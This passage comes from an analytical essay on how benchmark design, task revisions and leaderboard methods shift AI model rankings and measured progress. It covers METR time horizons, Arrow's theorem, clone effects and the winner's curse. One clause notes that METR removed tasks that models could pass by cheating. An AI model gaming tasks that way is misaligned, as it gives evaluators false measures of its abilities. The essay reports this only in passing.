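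Revisions have changed the order of models. Kimi K2.6 led DeepSeek V4 Pro by two points on version 4.0 and trailed it by one on version 4.1. DeepSeek V4 Pro has the shortest lag, but on the April scores it might not have qualified for the lag calculation, because Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro came out in the same week and scored higher.

Models from 2023 score near the bottom of the scale on tests built for 2026 models, and their order there is mostly noise. Version 4.1 ranks Solar Mini, from early 2024, above several stronger open models of its time, including Mixtral 8×7B and Llama-2-70B. yaroslavvb excluded Solar Mini by hand.

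### Changing only the task mix

Each revision of the index changes several things at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of changing the tasks. Researchers have isolated it by testing the same models on different sets of questions at the same time.

The experiment with four sampling schemes in *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* drew its tests from 32,954 English and 21,541 Korean questions in BenchHub. BenchHub contains 839,000 questions from 54 benchmarks, each question labeled by subject and required skill. The experiment copied the subject proportions of two existing evaluations, MixEval and Chatbot Arena. Humanities and social science make up more than half of MixEval but only 25.5% of Chatbot Arena.

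The most sensitive model's accuracy varied by 4.95 points across the schemes in English and 7.25 in Korean, about one and a half times the average. The researchers also compared each model's ranks under every pair of schemes. The difference was statistically significant in 53.3% of the English comparisons and 54.4% of the Korean ones, though with 100 draws per scheme, even a small shift can be significant.

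Models with similar totals often have different strengths, which is why the mix matters so much. Among pairs within five points of each other in English, the median gap in overall accuracy was 1.24 points, while the median gap within subjects was 4.70. (The subject proportions are approximate, because the model that assigned the labels got about 13% of subjects wrong in validation.)

In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) made a less visible change by removing the questions that most favoured some model families, such as Qwen or Llama, over others of similar ability. They kept the mix of subjects and difficulty constant.

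The study used the recorded answers of 1,823 to 5,000 models on each of five benchmarks and split the models' owners into two halves. It used the models from one half to estimate how much each question favoured particular model families. Within every combination of subject and difficulty, it kept the 50% of questions that showed the least favouritism and weighted them so that each combination counted as much as before. It then scored the other half's models on this shorter test, swapped the halves and repeated the process. Because any shorter test will reverse some close results, it also drew 1,000 random tests with the same length and mix for comparison.

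The table covers pairs of models from different families and owners that were within one percentage point of each other on the full benchmark.

| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Reversed on the selected questions | Reversed on random questions (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
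| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

Four of the five benchmarks had far more reversals than random shortening would produce. When two models were nearly tied on the full MMLU-Pro, the leader stayed ahead on the selected questions only slightly more often than chance. On WinoGrande the selection made no difference, because random shortening already reversed a third of the pairs. The broad rankings changed little on all five benchmarks, with only 2.5–4.2% of all pairs from different families changing places.

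Favouritism towards families is only part of the cause. In those four benchmarks, near-tied pairs from the same family also reversed about 10 points more often than they did on random questions, and no family gained consistently across benchmarks. Zheng and Yang chose their questions to test a specific weakness, so an ordinary update might reverse fewer pairs. Even so, their results are a reason not to read much into the one-point lead at the top of version 5.0 at its launch, when Claude Opus 5.5 had 58 and GPT-6 Astra had 57.

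### Keeping the questions that models fail

Publishers can also make a test harder through adversarial selection, in which they keep questions that current models got wrong. The models used for filtering therefore start with low scores, and part of any later rise comes from how the questions were chosen.

Suppose a model attempts 1,000 questions, with a 90% chance of solving each of the first 500 and a 10% chance of solving each of the rest. It will fail about 50 of the first group and 450 of the second, and the publisher keeps only those 500 questions. The model's score on them is zero by construction. But on a second attempt it will solve about 45 of the 50 and 45 of the 450, for a score of about 18%. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The model failed some questions by bad luck and is unlikely to be as unlucky on them again.

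Scoring the model on a fresh attempt removes the false rise from 0 to 18, but the test still concentrates on that model's weak spots. Suppose a new model would also solve half of the original 1,000 questions, but its weak spots are unrelated to the first model's. It will score about 50% on the kept questions and appear 32 points better, even though the two models do equally well on the original set. Real models share many weaknesses, so the gap will usually be smaller in practice.

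The CritPt test in version 5.0 uses a mild form of this selection. The revised set had 70 physics questions, and Artificial Analysis dropped the 30 that seven leading models had all solved in each of five attempts. A question was dropped only if all 35 answers were correct, so one unlucky wrong answer was enough to keep it in.

Dropping the questions still changes scores considerably. GPT-6 Astra got 72% on the remaining 40 questions. If it was one of the seven, it had solved all 30 dropped questions, and its score on the full set would be (30 + 0.72 × 40) / 70 = 84%. Dropping questions that both models solve also magnifies the difference between their scores, in this case by a factor of 70/40 = 1.75. Claude Opus 5.5 was 11 points behind GPT-6 Astra on the 40 questions. If both were among the seven, the gap on all 70 would be about 6 points.

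Other changes can raise the score at the same time. The best CritPt result was 11.5% in January, and GPT-5.5 reached 27% in April on the same version of the index. Between that 27% and the 72% in October, the test's creators revised the questions, the firm removed the easiest ones, and models got a tool for running code. The difference between those two scores therefore doesn't measure how much the models themselves improved.

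Replacing saturated questions changes scores less when those questions are a minor part of a revision. For version 5.0, the firm also removed saturated and public questions from AA-Omniscience, added new ones and corrected faulty ones. Scores fell by 2 points on average, and the median change was 0.6.

The same kind of selection happens with whole benchmarks. The firm's new tests for version 4.0 included CritPt, on which even the best models did badly. The top score then rose from about 50 to 60 in under four months. The models behind that rise were better, but the number of points gained also depended on the firm's choice of tests with so much room for improvement.

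## How a new task set changes the measured speed of progress

A new task set changes the measured speed of progress only when it changes the scores of old and new models by different factors. If it halved every model's score, a chart of progress would shift down, but its slope on a logarithmic scale would stay the same. Scores changed unevenly in January 2026, when METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, revised the tasks behind its time horizon chart. The estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the two estimates used mostly the same models.

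### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, a measure of task length. It is the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The model usually works several times faster than humans do.

METR first needs to know how long each task takes a human. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. METR pays skilled professionals to make timed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two. Where there are no reliable times, it uses an estimate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that 29% of the tasks rely on such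 estimates.

Each model then attempts each task several times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which amounts to

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 50% whatever the slope. With *h* at 60 minutes and β at 1, the model should pass 80% of its attempts at 15-minute tasks and 20% of its attempts at four-hour tasks.

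The last step is to plot the horizons of leading models against their release dates, on a scale where each doubling has the same height, and fit a straight line. A line that climbs from 10 minutes to 80 in 390 days represents three doublings, or one every 130 days.

The choice of tasks matters because human time is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for a model. METR reports that among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Adding more tasks of either kind would change GPT-5's measured time horizon.

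New tasks can also move two models' measured horizons in opposite directions. Suppose an old model solves five of ten 8-minute tasks and a new model solves five of ten 5-hour tasks, so their horizons are about 8 minutes and 5 hours. The evaluator then adds ten tasks of each length. The old model solves two of the added short tasks, so its success rate at 8 minutes drops to 35% and its horizon shrinks. The new model solves eight of the added long tasks, so its success rate at 5 hours rises to 65% and its horizon grows. Progress from the old model to the new one now looks faster than it did with the original tasks.

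### The January 2026 revision

METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. The new tasks came from HCAST, its existing collection of software tasks, and had passed quality checks too late for the original paper. Most of the removals and changes dealt with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or tasks that a model could pass by cheating.

| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
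| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Models | 33 | 14 |
| Doubling time, 2019–2025 | 196 days | 196 days (spliced) |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The number of models fell because some were no longer available, some needed a different test setup, and others had been too far behind the leaders to affect the trend. METR published old and new horizons for seven models:

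| Model | Release | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106) | November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

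Horizon estimates fell for the two GPT-4 versions and rose for every 2025 model, which makes measured progress faster. For example, GPT-4 (1106) and Claude Opus 4.5 came out 749 days apart. In version 1.0, the later model's horizon was 34 times as long (289 / 8.5), which is 5.09 doublings, or one every 147 days. In version 1.1, it was 89 times as long (320 / 3.6), which is 6.47 doublings, or one every 116 days.

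Almost nine-tenths of the extra growth in this pair comes from GPT-4's lower figure. Growth rates depend on ratios, and GPT-4's horizon more than halved, even though it fell by only five minutes while Opus 4.5's rose by 31.

METR described progress since 2023 as 20% more rapid under version 1.1, but that figure is the approximate fall in the doubling time, from 165.3 to 130.8 days (21%). Speed is the number of doublings in a given period, so it rises by 165.3 / 130.8 − 1 = 26%. Horizons grew 4.6-fold a year under version 1.0 and 6.9-fold a year under version 1.1.

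The difference grows quickly in forecasts. Starting from 320 minutes in late November 2025, a doubling time of 165 days leads to about 29 hours by the end of 2026, while one of 131 days leads to about 45. Cotra (2026) describes facing the same choice between rates in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. When she made her forecast in mid-January, the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but she settled on 24 because the recent pace might be faster.

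Researchers also use the new rate in their own models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) converts the new doubling time of 131 days into a continuous growth rate of 1.93 a year, with a range of 1.57 to 2.36. The old doubling time would have given 1.53, just below that range.

METR also changed the list of models, but the models it left out don't seem to explain the drop from 165 to 131 days. A straight-line fit through the seven models in the table gives a doubling time of about 174 days with the old horizons and 138 with the new ones, also a fall of 21%.

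The 2019–2025 doubling time stayed at 196 days partly because METR didn't rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. It combined their old horizons with new ones for later models, so the earliest points on the two trend lines are identical. GPT-4's new horizon is lower and those of the 2025 models are higher, so the new points fit a straight line slightly less well, but the slope of the best-fit line hardly changes.

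The drop from 165 days in 2025 to 131 in 2026 is a composition artifact and doesn't show that AI progress sped up in between. If the new tasks are better, as METR believes, progress since 2023 had been faster than first estimated. METR accepted a slight change in what it was measuring to get a better suite.

### New tasks or new test software?

METR replaced its test software in the same revision, moving from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source one from the UK AI Security Institute. To separate the two changes, it ran some models on both systems with the old tasks and on both with the new ones. Three models have a result for all four combinations, in minutes:

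| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

The new tasks account for the rise in o3's time horizon. They lengthened it under both the old and the new software, while the new software shortened it on the old tasks and made almost no difference on the new ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon barely changed.

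The cause of the change in GPT-4o's time horizon is less clear. Changing only the software reduced it from 9.2 minutes to 6, and so did changing only the tasks. METR concluded that software caused a relatively small share of the changes overall, but for GPT-4o, software's share depends on which change is made first.

The older models contributed most to the steeper trend. METR tested one of them, the March 2023 version of GPT-4, on the new tasks with the old software, because OpenAI withdrew the model before METR switched software. Its measured horizon was still 35% lower than on the old tasks, so the new software can't explain that drop.

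Random variation between runs also explains some of the movement. Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimate rose from 122 to 164 minutes on the old tasks when only the software changed, but a task-by-task comparison of its scores found no statistically significant difference.

### What the confidence intervals cover

The old estimate of the doubling time since 2023 had a 95% confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. The new estimate is 131 days, just inside that range, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. At first sight, the revision looks compatible with chance.

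METR gets these intervals by bootstrapping. It redraws task families, tasks and attempts at random from its data, recalculates the result, and repeats this many times. The interval therefore indicates how much the estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks of the same kind. But 155 of the 228 tasks were already in the old suite, and 102 of those hadn't changed, so chance should change the estimate less than the interval suggests. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and redrawing the old tasks can't show the effect of that difference.

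Having more long tasks narrowed the intervals. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit fell from 4.4 times the estimate in version 1.0 to 2.3 times in version 1.1.

They leave out errors in the human times. METR estimated in March 2026 that 80% of single human attempts come within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Most of the long tasks in version 1.1 have only an expert estimate.

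Such errors affect the horizons much more than their growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the human times and found that a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor doesn't affect their growth rate. An error could still change the growth rate if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, because it would then increase with task length.

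Nguyen and Fithian question whether doubling the time horizon means the same thing at every point on the scale. They reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 (1106)'s two horizons, 8.5 and 3.6 minutes, are both in the 2-to-30-minute range.

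The early horizons are not very reliable as literal task lengths, but they are more reliable as a measure of general ability on METR's tasks. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated ability directly and put it on METR's scale, the results were almost identical to METR's horizons.

### Movement from the analysis alone

Horizons can also change when the tasks, models and attempts all stay the same. On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The old calculation included a penalty on steep curves, which made every curve a little too shallow. This tended to lengthen the horizons of strong models and shorten those of weak ones.

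The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones, so it partly offset the January revision's effect on the doubling time. If Claude Opus 4.5 had lost the full 20% and GPT-4 (1106) had stayed at 3.6 minutes, the doubling time between them would have risen from 116 days to 122, a smaller change than the 31 days from the new tasks.

Using a different curve matters most for models near the limit of the suite, which had no tasks longer than 30 hours. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, the horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the altered results were strictly better. Removing the few failures on very easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it fell to 50% at a shorter task length.

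The reasonable alternatives METR tried lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. METR still regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over 7. Nearly all of that drop came from removing a handful of machine-learning research tasks on which the model had scored high. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR considers the scores legitimate.

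### Longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026

By spring, version 1.1 was nearly too easy to measure the best models. Cotra, who now works at METR, gave the interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next set of results in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the addition of tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and of more open-ended tasks that call for judgement.

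The longer tasks extend the old scale upwards. Newsroom America reports that models are still improving exponentially on tasks with checkable answers. But a doubling time from the new suite isn't safely comparable with the 131 days for models since 2023 or the 89 days for models since 2024, because both the tasks and the models have changed.

Extending the scale also assumes that an extra hour of human time adds as much difficulty on the new tasks as on the old ones. Nguyen and Fithian see no prior reason to expect this. The relation between human time and difficulty could flatten again beyond 30 hours, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, and horizons would then rise sharply without a matching gain in ability. It could also become steeper, and progress would then seem to stall. A bridge run, which tests the same models on both sets of tasks, would help show which is happening.

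One finding of acceleration held after the January change of tasks. In both versions, the doubling time gets shorter as the starting date gets later: 196, 165 and 109 days in version 1.0, and 196, 131 and 89 days in version 1.1. The last figure in each series doesn't depend on the 2023 versions of GPT-4, whose horizons fell so much. But the two versions share most of their tasks, so they don't independently confirm the acceleration.

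Better support comes from a measure that doesn't rely on METR's task suite. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the assessment's central estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had also about doubled. Outsiders can't fully check the assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

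Models have improved at work that needs judgement, but there is no comparable growth rate for it. In one of the new tasks, models had to design AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Even so, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Grades like these can't be used to calculate a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, according to Newsroom America.

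*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons on METR's scale with internal data on ordinary work at OpenAI and Google, using the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. The horizons on METR's scale were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

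Naam inferred the horizons on METR's scale from Epoch Capabilities Index scores instead of measuring them directly, but the difference in level is still too large for the modelling choices METR tested to explain. The evidence on growth is weaker because four months is only about one doubling on METR's trend.

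## Scores that depend on which other models are listed

Adding a model to a leaderboard can lower the mean win rates of the models already listed. It can also reverse the order of two of them.

Suppose model A beats model B on two of three tasks. With no other models on the list, A leads by 0.67 to 0.33. The publisher then adds C and D, which finish below both A and B on the two tasks A won. On the third, they finish below B but above A.

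| Win rates | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, with two models listed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| B, with two models listed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| A, with four models listed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| B, with four models listed | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

B now leads by 0.78 to 0.67, although neither A nor B has changed. A mean win rate in effect counts places. A is still one place ahead of B on each of the first two tasks, but B's lead on the third has grown from one place to three, and three places outweigh two. (Adding only C would have produced a tie at 0.67.)

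This breaks the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the rule that the order of A and B should not depend on whether C is listed. A reasonable objection to the rule is that if two models fit between B and A on the third task, B's lead there may be large, and a list of two models can't show that. But the number of models in the gap is weak evidence of its size, because it depends on what developers happened to release and what the publisher happened to test.

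### Arrow's theorem with tasks as voters

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining rankings can meet four reasonable conditions at once when there are three or more candidates. The method must produce a consistent overall ranking whatever the individual rankings look like. If every voter prefers one candidate to another, the overall ranking must place the preferred candidate higher. No single voter may dictate the result. The overall order of any two candidates may depend only on how the voters rank those two.

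Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply Arrow's impossibility theorem to AI benchmarks by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. Under the mean win rate, no single task dictates the ranking, and a model that beats another on every task ranks above it. The theorem implies that a ranking with both properties can't also be independent of irrelevant alternatives, so adding or removing a third model can change the order of two others.

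The theorem covers only methods that use rankings. It does not apply to an average of scores, where each model's average depends only on its own results. But if scores run from 20 to 80 on one task and from 70 to 74 on another, the first task decides nearly every comparison, which makes it almost a dictator in the theorem's sense.

Zhang and Hardt then measured two properties of existing benchmarks. Diversity is how much model rankings differ between tasks, on a scale from 0 (full agreement) to 1 (no more agreement than chance). Sensitivity is how much the overall ranking can change while the models' order on every task stays the same.

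For benchmarks that average scores, they replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This pulls every model's score towards the guessing level, so the task keeps its ranking but counts for less in the average. An algorithm searched for the amounts of noise that would disturb the overall ranking most. These are results for two older language-understanding suites, GLUE and SuperGLUE, and for the more varied Open LLM Leaderboard:

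| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs of models reversed | Largest move, as a share of the maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

Across seven such benchmarks, diversity correlated at 0.96 with the share of reversed pairs and at 0.77 with the largest move. The charts also include artificial benchmarks with identical or random tasks, which may strengthen the correlations. The reversals and moves are worst cases, because the search could randomise 99% of a task's answers, which nearly removes the task. When at least half of each task's answers had to stay intact, 13% of pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard could still change places.

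For eleven benchmarks that use win rates, the test was closer to the example with C and D. Zhang and Hardt ranked the top fifth of the models alone, then searched the rest for the additions that would change this ranking most. The correlations were weaker, at 0.61 and 0.50. On more than half of these benchmarks, some model moved by at least half the maximum. Seven of the eleven cover only 26 models each, though, so their top fifth is about five models and half the maximum is two places.

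### A way around the theorem

Arrow's theorem assumes that a method must handle every possible set of rankings. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks don't need such a method, because real results follow patterns. They treat metrics such as accuracy, speed and answer length as the voters, with each metric ranking the models on a single dataset.

The problem appears in Stanford's results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. When 15 models are ranked in world history by their average place on three metrics, Claude 3 Opus comes third. Adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15, moves Claude 3 Opus down to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Similar reversals occur in 44 of the 57 subjects.

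An alternative is pairwise majority, which ranks A above B if A beats B on more measures than B beats A. In the example with three tasks, A beats B on two, so it stays ahead whichever other models are listed. The weakness of this method is that the majorities can form a cycle. On formal logic, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on speed and length. No ranking can satisfy all three majorities.

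Such circles can't occur if the voters' rankings have enough structure. For an odd number of voters, single-peakedness is enough. It means the models can be arranged in a line, for example from small to large, so that each metric ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it on either side. Gordienko and colleagues tested for this and two other structures in 3,486 combinations of models and metrics. In 46.5% of the combinations, at least one of the three structures was present in all 57 subjects. Majority voting often works without these structures, too. It gave a consistent ranking in 94% of individual cases, compared with 67% for random rankings.

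Those figures are favourable partly because most of the model sets had only three to five models and many combinations included several nearly identical accuracy metrics. With one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, 81% of rankings were consistent. On OpenML, a collection of machine-learning datasets, 40 of 80 were.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Gordienko and colleagues found the helpful structures more often when the metrics agreed with each other, and Zhang and Hardt found stable rankings where the tasks agreed. A suite that deliberately covers very different abilities is therefore less protected against rankings that change with the models listed. It remains unknown how often a majority vote across dozens of varied tasks would produce a consistent ranking, because the main tests in *Beyond Arrow* used three to six metrics as voters.

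### Several versions of one model

Developers often list several versions of a model, and these near-copies can change how other companies' models rank. Suppose that D, in the first example, is a minor update of C. When the list includes C but not D, A and B are tied. Adding D puts B ahead, even though D's results provide almost no information about A and B beyond what C's already provided.

Arena ratings are less exposed, because a Bradley-Terry fit takes the strength of opponents into account. If all users judge by the same standard and the formula holds, one model's odds against another don't depend on who else is listed. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, prove that under these conditions, a newcomer's effect on the other ratings shrinks as the numbers of votes and models grow. They also ran simulations based on Arena's ratings from January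 2026. Submitting a copy improved some models' own rank by up to about two places through this effect, though the average gain was around zero. (A copy also gives its developer another chance at a lucky rating, which is a separate advantage.)

The protection fails when users want different things. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues describe six models that 60% of users rank in one order and 40% in the reverse order. A Bradley-Terry fit gives each model a single strength, so it cannot describe both groups. It reproduces the majority's order, and its top three are the models that the other 40% like least.

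Near-copies can then change the ratings of other models. In this invented example, X beats Y in direct votes, but Y does better against a third model, Z:

| | Against X | Against Y | Against Z | Average with one Z | Average with two Zs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 50% | 55.0% | 53.3% |
| Y | 40% | – | 65% | 52.5% | 56.7% |

If a single strength score could describe each model, X would be stronger than Y and would also do better against Z. Adding a second version of Z counts Y's best match-up twice, which moves Y ahead of X. Hays and colleagues show that Bradley-Terry ratings rank models by average win rate when every pair of models gets the same number of votes, so in that case the second version of Z changes those ratings in the same way.

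Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, propose a remedy in which near-copies share their influence. Each item is a point in a space where similar items lie close together, and its weight is the fraction of the space that is closer to it than to any other item.

| Position | Weight before | Weight after adding a near-copy |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
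| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1), the near-copy | – | 0.395 |

The original and its copy together have a weight of 0.42, not much more than the 0.375 the original had alone. The fit then weights each comparison by the product of its two items' weights, which ranks the items by their weighted average win rates. If the two versions of Z each count half, X leads again, 55% to 52.5%.

With this method, the order of two models can still depend on which others are listed. If C and D each count half in the first example, A and B tie, as they would if only C had been added, and A doesn't regain its original lead.

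Procaccia and colleagues designed the method for reward models, which learn from people's choices to score a chatbot's answers. In their experiment, a language model simulated annotators with different tastes and compared descriptions of Paris. Adding near-copies changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art under the standard fit, but the scores stayed roughly the same under the weighted fit.

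To apply this to a leaderboard, the publisher would need a reliable measure of how similar two models are. Hays and colleagues point out that a platform may not have access to a model's internals, and that a developer could slightly alter a copy to avoid detection.

### Missing scores

Many models lack results on some tests. The simplest solution is to average the scores each model does have, but this rewards developers for leaving out weak results. Suppose model P would score 80, 70 and 30 on three tests, while model Q scores 75, 65 and 60. Across all three tests, Q averages 66.7 and P averages 60. If P's developer withholds the third result, P's average rises to 75, which puts it ahead of Q.

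The publisher has several other options. In this example, the remaining models average 65 on the first two tests and 45 on the third.

| Treatment of the gap | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Average the tests taken | 75.0 | 66.7 |
| Drop the third test for everyone | 75.0 | 70.0 |
| Drop P from the list | – | 66.7 |
| Fill in zero | 50.0 | 66.7 |
| Fill in the other models' average (45) | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| Predict P's score from its other results (55) | 68.3 | 66.7 |

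Dropping the test treats all models alike, but it lets P's developer choose the test set by withholding results. Dropping the model removes the incentive to withhold them. *Beyond Arrow* drops Google's Gemini Pro, which had results for only five of the 57 subjects. But removing a model from a win-rate leaderboard can change the other models' scores.

Counting a missing score as zero discourages omissions, but it also lowers the ranking of a model that nobody has had time to test. A zero makes more sense when the score is missing because the model lacks the ability being tested. In HLE-Diamond, one of the tests in the Artificial Analysis index, 272 of the 1,000 questions include images. A model that can't process images receives only the text of those questions, and the firm still scores it on all 1,000.

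A more refined way to fill in missing scores is to estimate them from the scores of similar models. Zhang and Hardt did this for the win-rate benchmarks, and they warn that it may have made their diversity estimates less accurate. It may also be one reason the correlations are weaker for those benchmarks.

A statistical model goes further and predicts the missing score from all the available data on the tests and models. In the table, P scores 10 points higher than the others on the tests it has taken, so its predicted score on the third is 45 + 10 = 55. That is a fair guess if the result is missing by accident. Here it is 25 points too high, because P's developer left out the test on which P is unusually weak.

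A Bradley-Terry fit is also a model of this kind, since it needs only the comparisons that exist. *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (2026) compared it with other ways of ranking recommendation algorithms when some results were missing. It measured how often sets of three algorithms were ordered consistently, meaning that if the first beat the second and the second beat the third, the first also beat the third. With Bradley-Terry, the share of consistent sets stayed almost constant as more results went missing. A consistent ranking can still be wrong, particularly if developers choose which results to leave out.

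Missing scores are most common among older models, so they can distort trend lines. Suppose an index gives a 2023 model an estimated score of 10 and a 2025 model a measured score of 50. The apparent gain is 20 points a year, but if the older model would really have scored 16, the gain was only 17 points a year. The error is worse if the publisher estimated the missing scores by assuming steady progress, because the chart will then show steady progress whether or not it happened. Readers can check the trend by recalculating it from measured scores alone, provided the publisher has marked which scores are estimates.

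### Freezing a rating when a model is added

Artificial Analysis freezes each model's AA-Briefcase rating when the model joins the index, so that adding new models doesn't change old scores. GPT-5.5 at medium effort anchors the scale with a rating of 1000, which converts to 25 out of 100 on this component. Ratings below 500 count as 0, and ratings above 2500 count as 100.

Freezing also preserves mistakes. If later comparisons show that a model's rating was 100 points too high, the model keeps an extra 0.75 points on the index, close to the one-point gap at the top of version 5.0.

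The order in which models join the list can also matter, because a frozen score depends on the models already listed but not on later ones. If a publisher froze the mean win rates in the first example, A would lead permanently if A and B had joined before C and D, while B would if they had joined after C and D. Bradley-Terry ratings depend less on the list than win rates do, so the effect on AA-Briefcase should be smaller.

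A frozen rating also depends on the judges and formula used to calculate it. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the language models that judge AA-Briefcase's paired comparisons. Soon afterwards it adopted a new fitting formula that allows for differences in the judges' reliability, which shifted the ratings but largely kept their order. After such a change, the publisher can keep the old ratings, which leaves old and new models on slightly different scales, or recalculate them all, which changes the scores that freezing was meant to keep fixed. Artificial Analysis updated the frozen ratings for GDPval-AA, which was also in the index while version 4.0 was current, resetting them to their latest values after a revision to deal with software failures during testing.

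## Entering only the best of several private versions

A developer that tests several versions of a model and enters only the one with the highest rating will, on average, enter an overrated model. Luck affects every rating, and the highest rating probably benefited from it more than the others did. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value.

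The best-known case in AI comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of Chatbot Arena. It counted 27 private versions of Meta's models on the site in the run-up to Llama 4's release. Meta then made one model public, and it took second place on the leaderboard.

### How large the inflation is

Suppose a developer tests *N* equally good versions, and each rating equals the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation *s*.

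With two equally capable versions, the higher rating equals the average of the two plus half the gap between them. The average is unbiased, so the higher rating is inflated by half the expected gap. If the rating errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation *s*, the gap averages 1.13*s*, and the higher rating is 0.56*s* too high on average.

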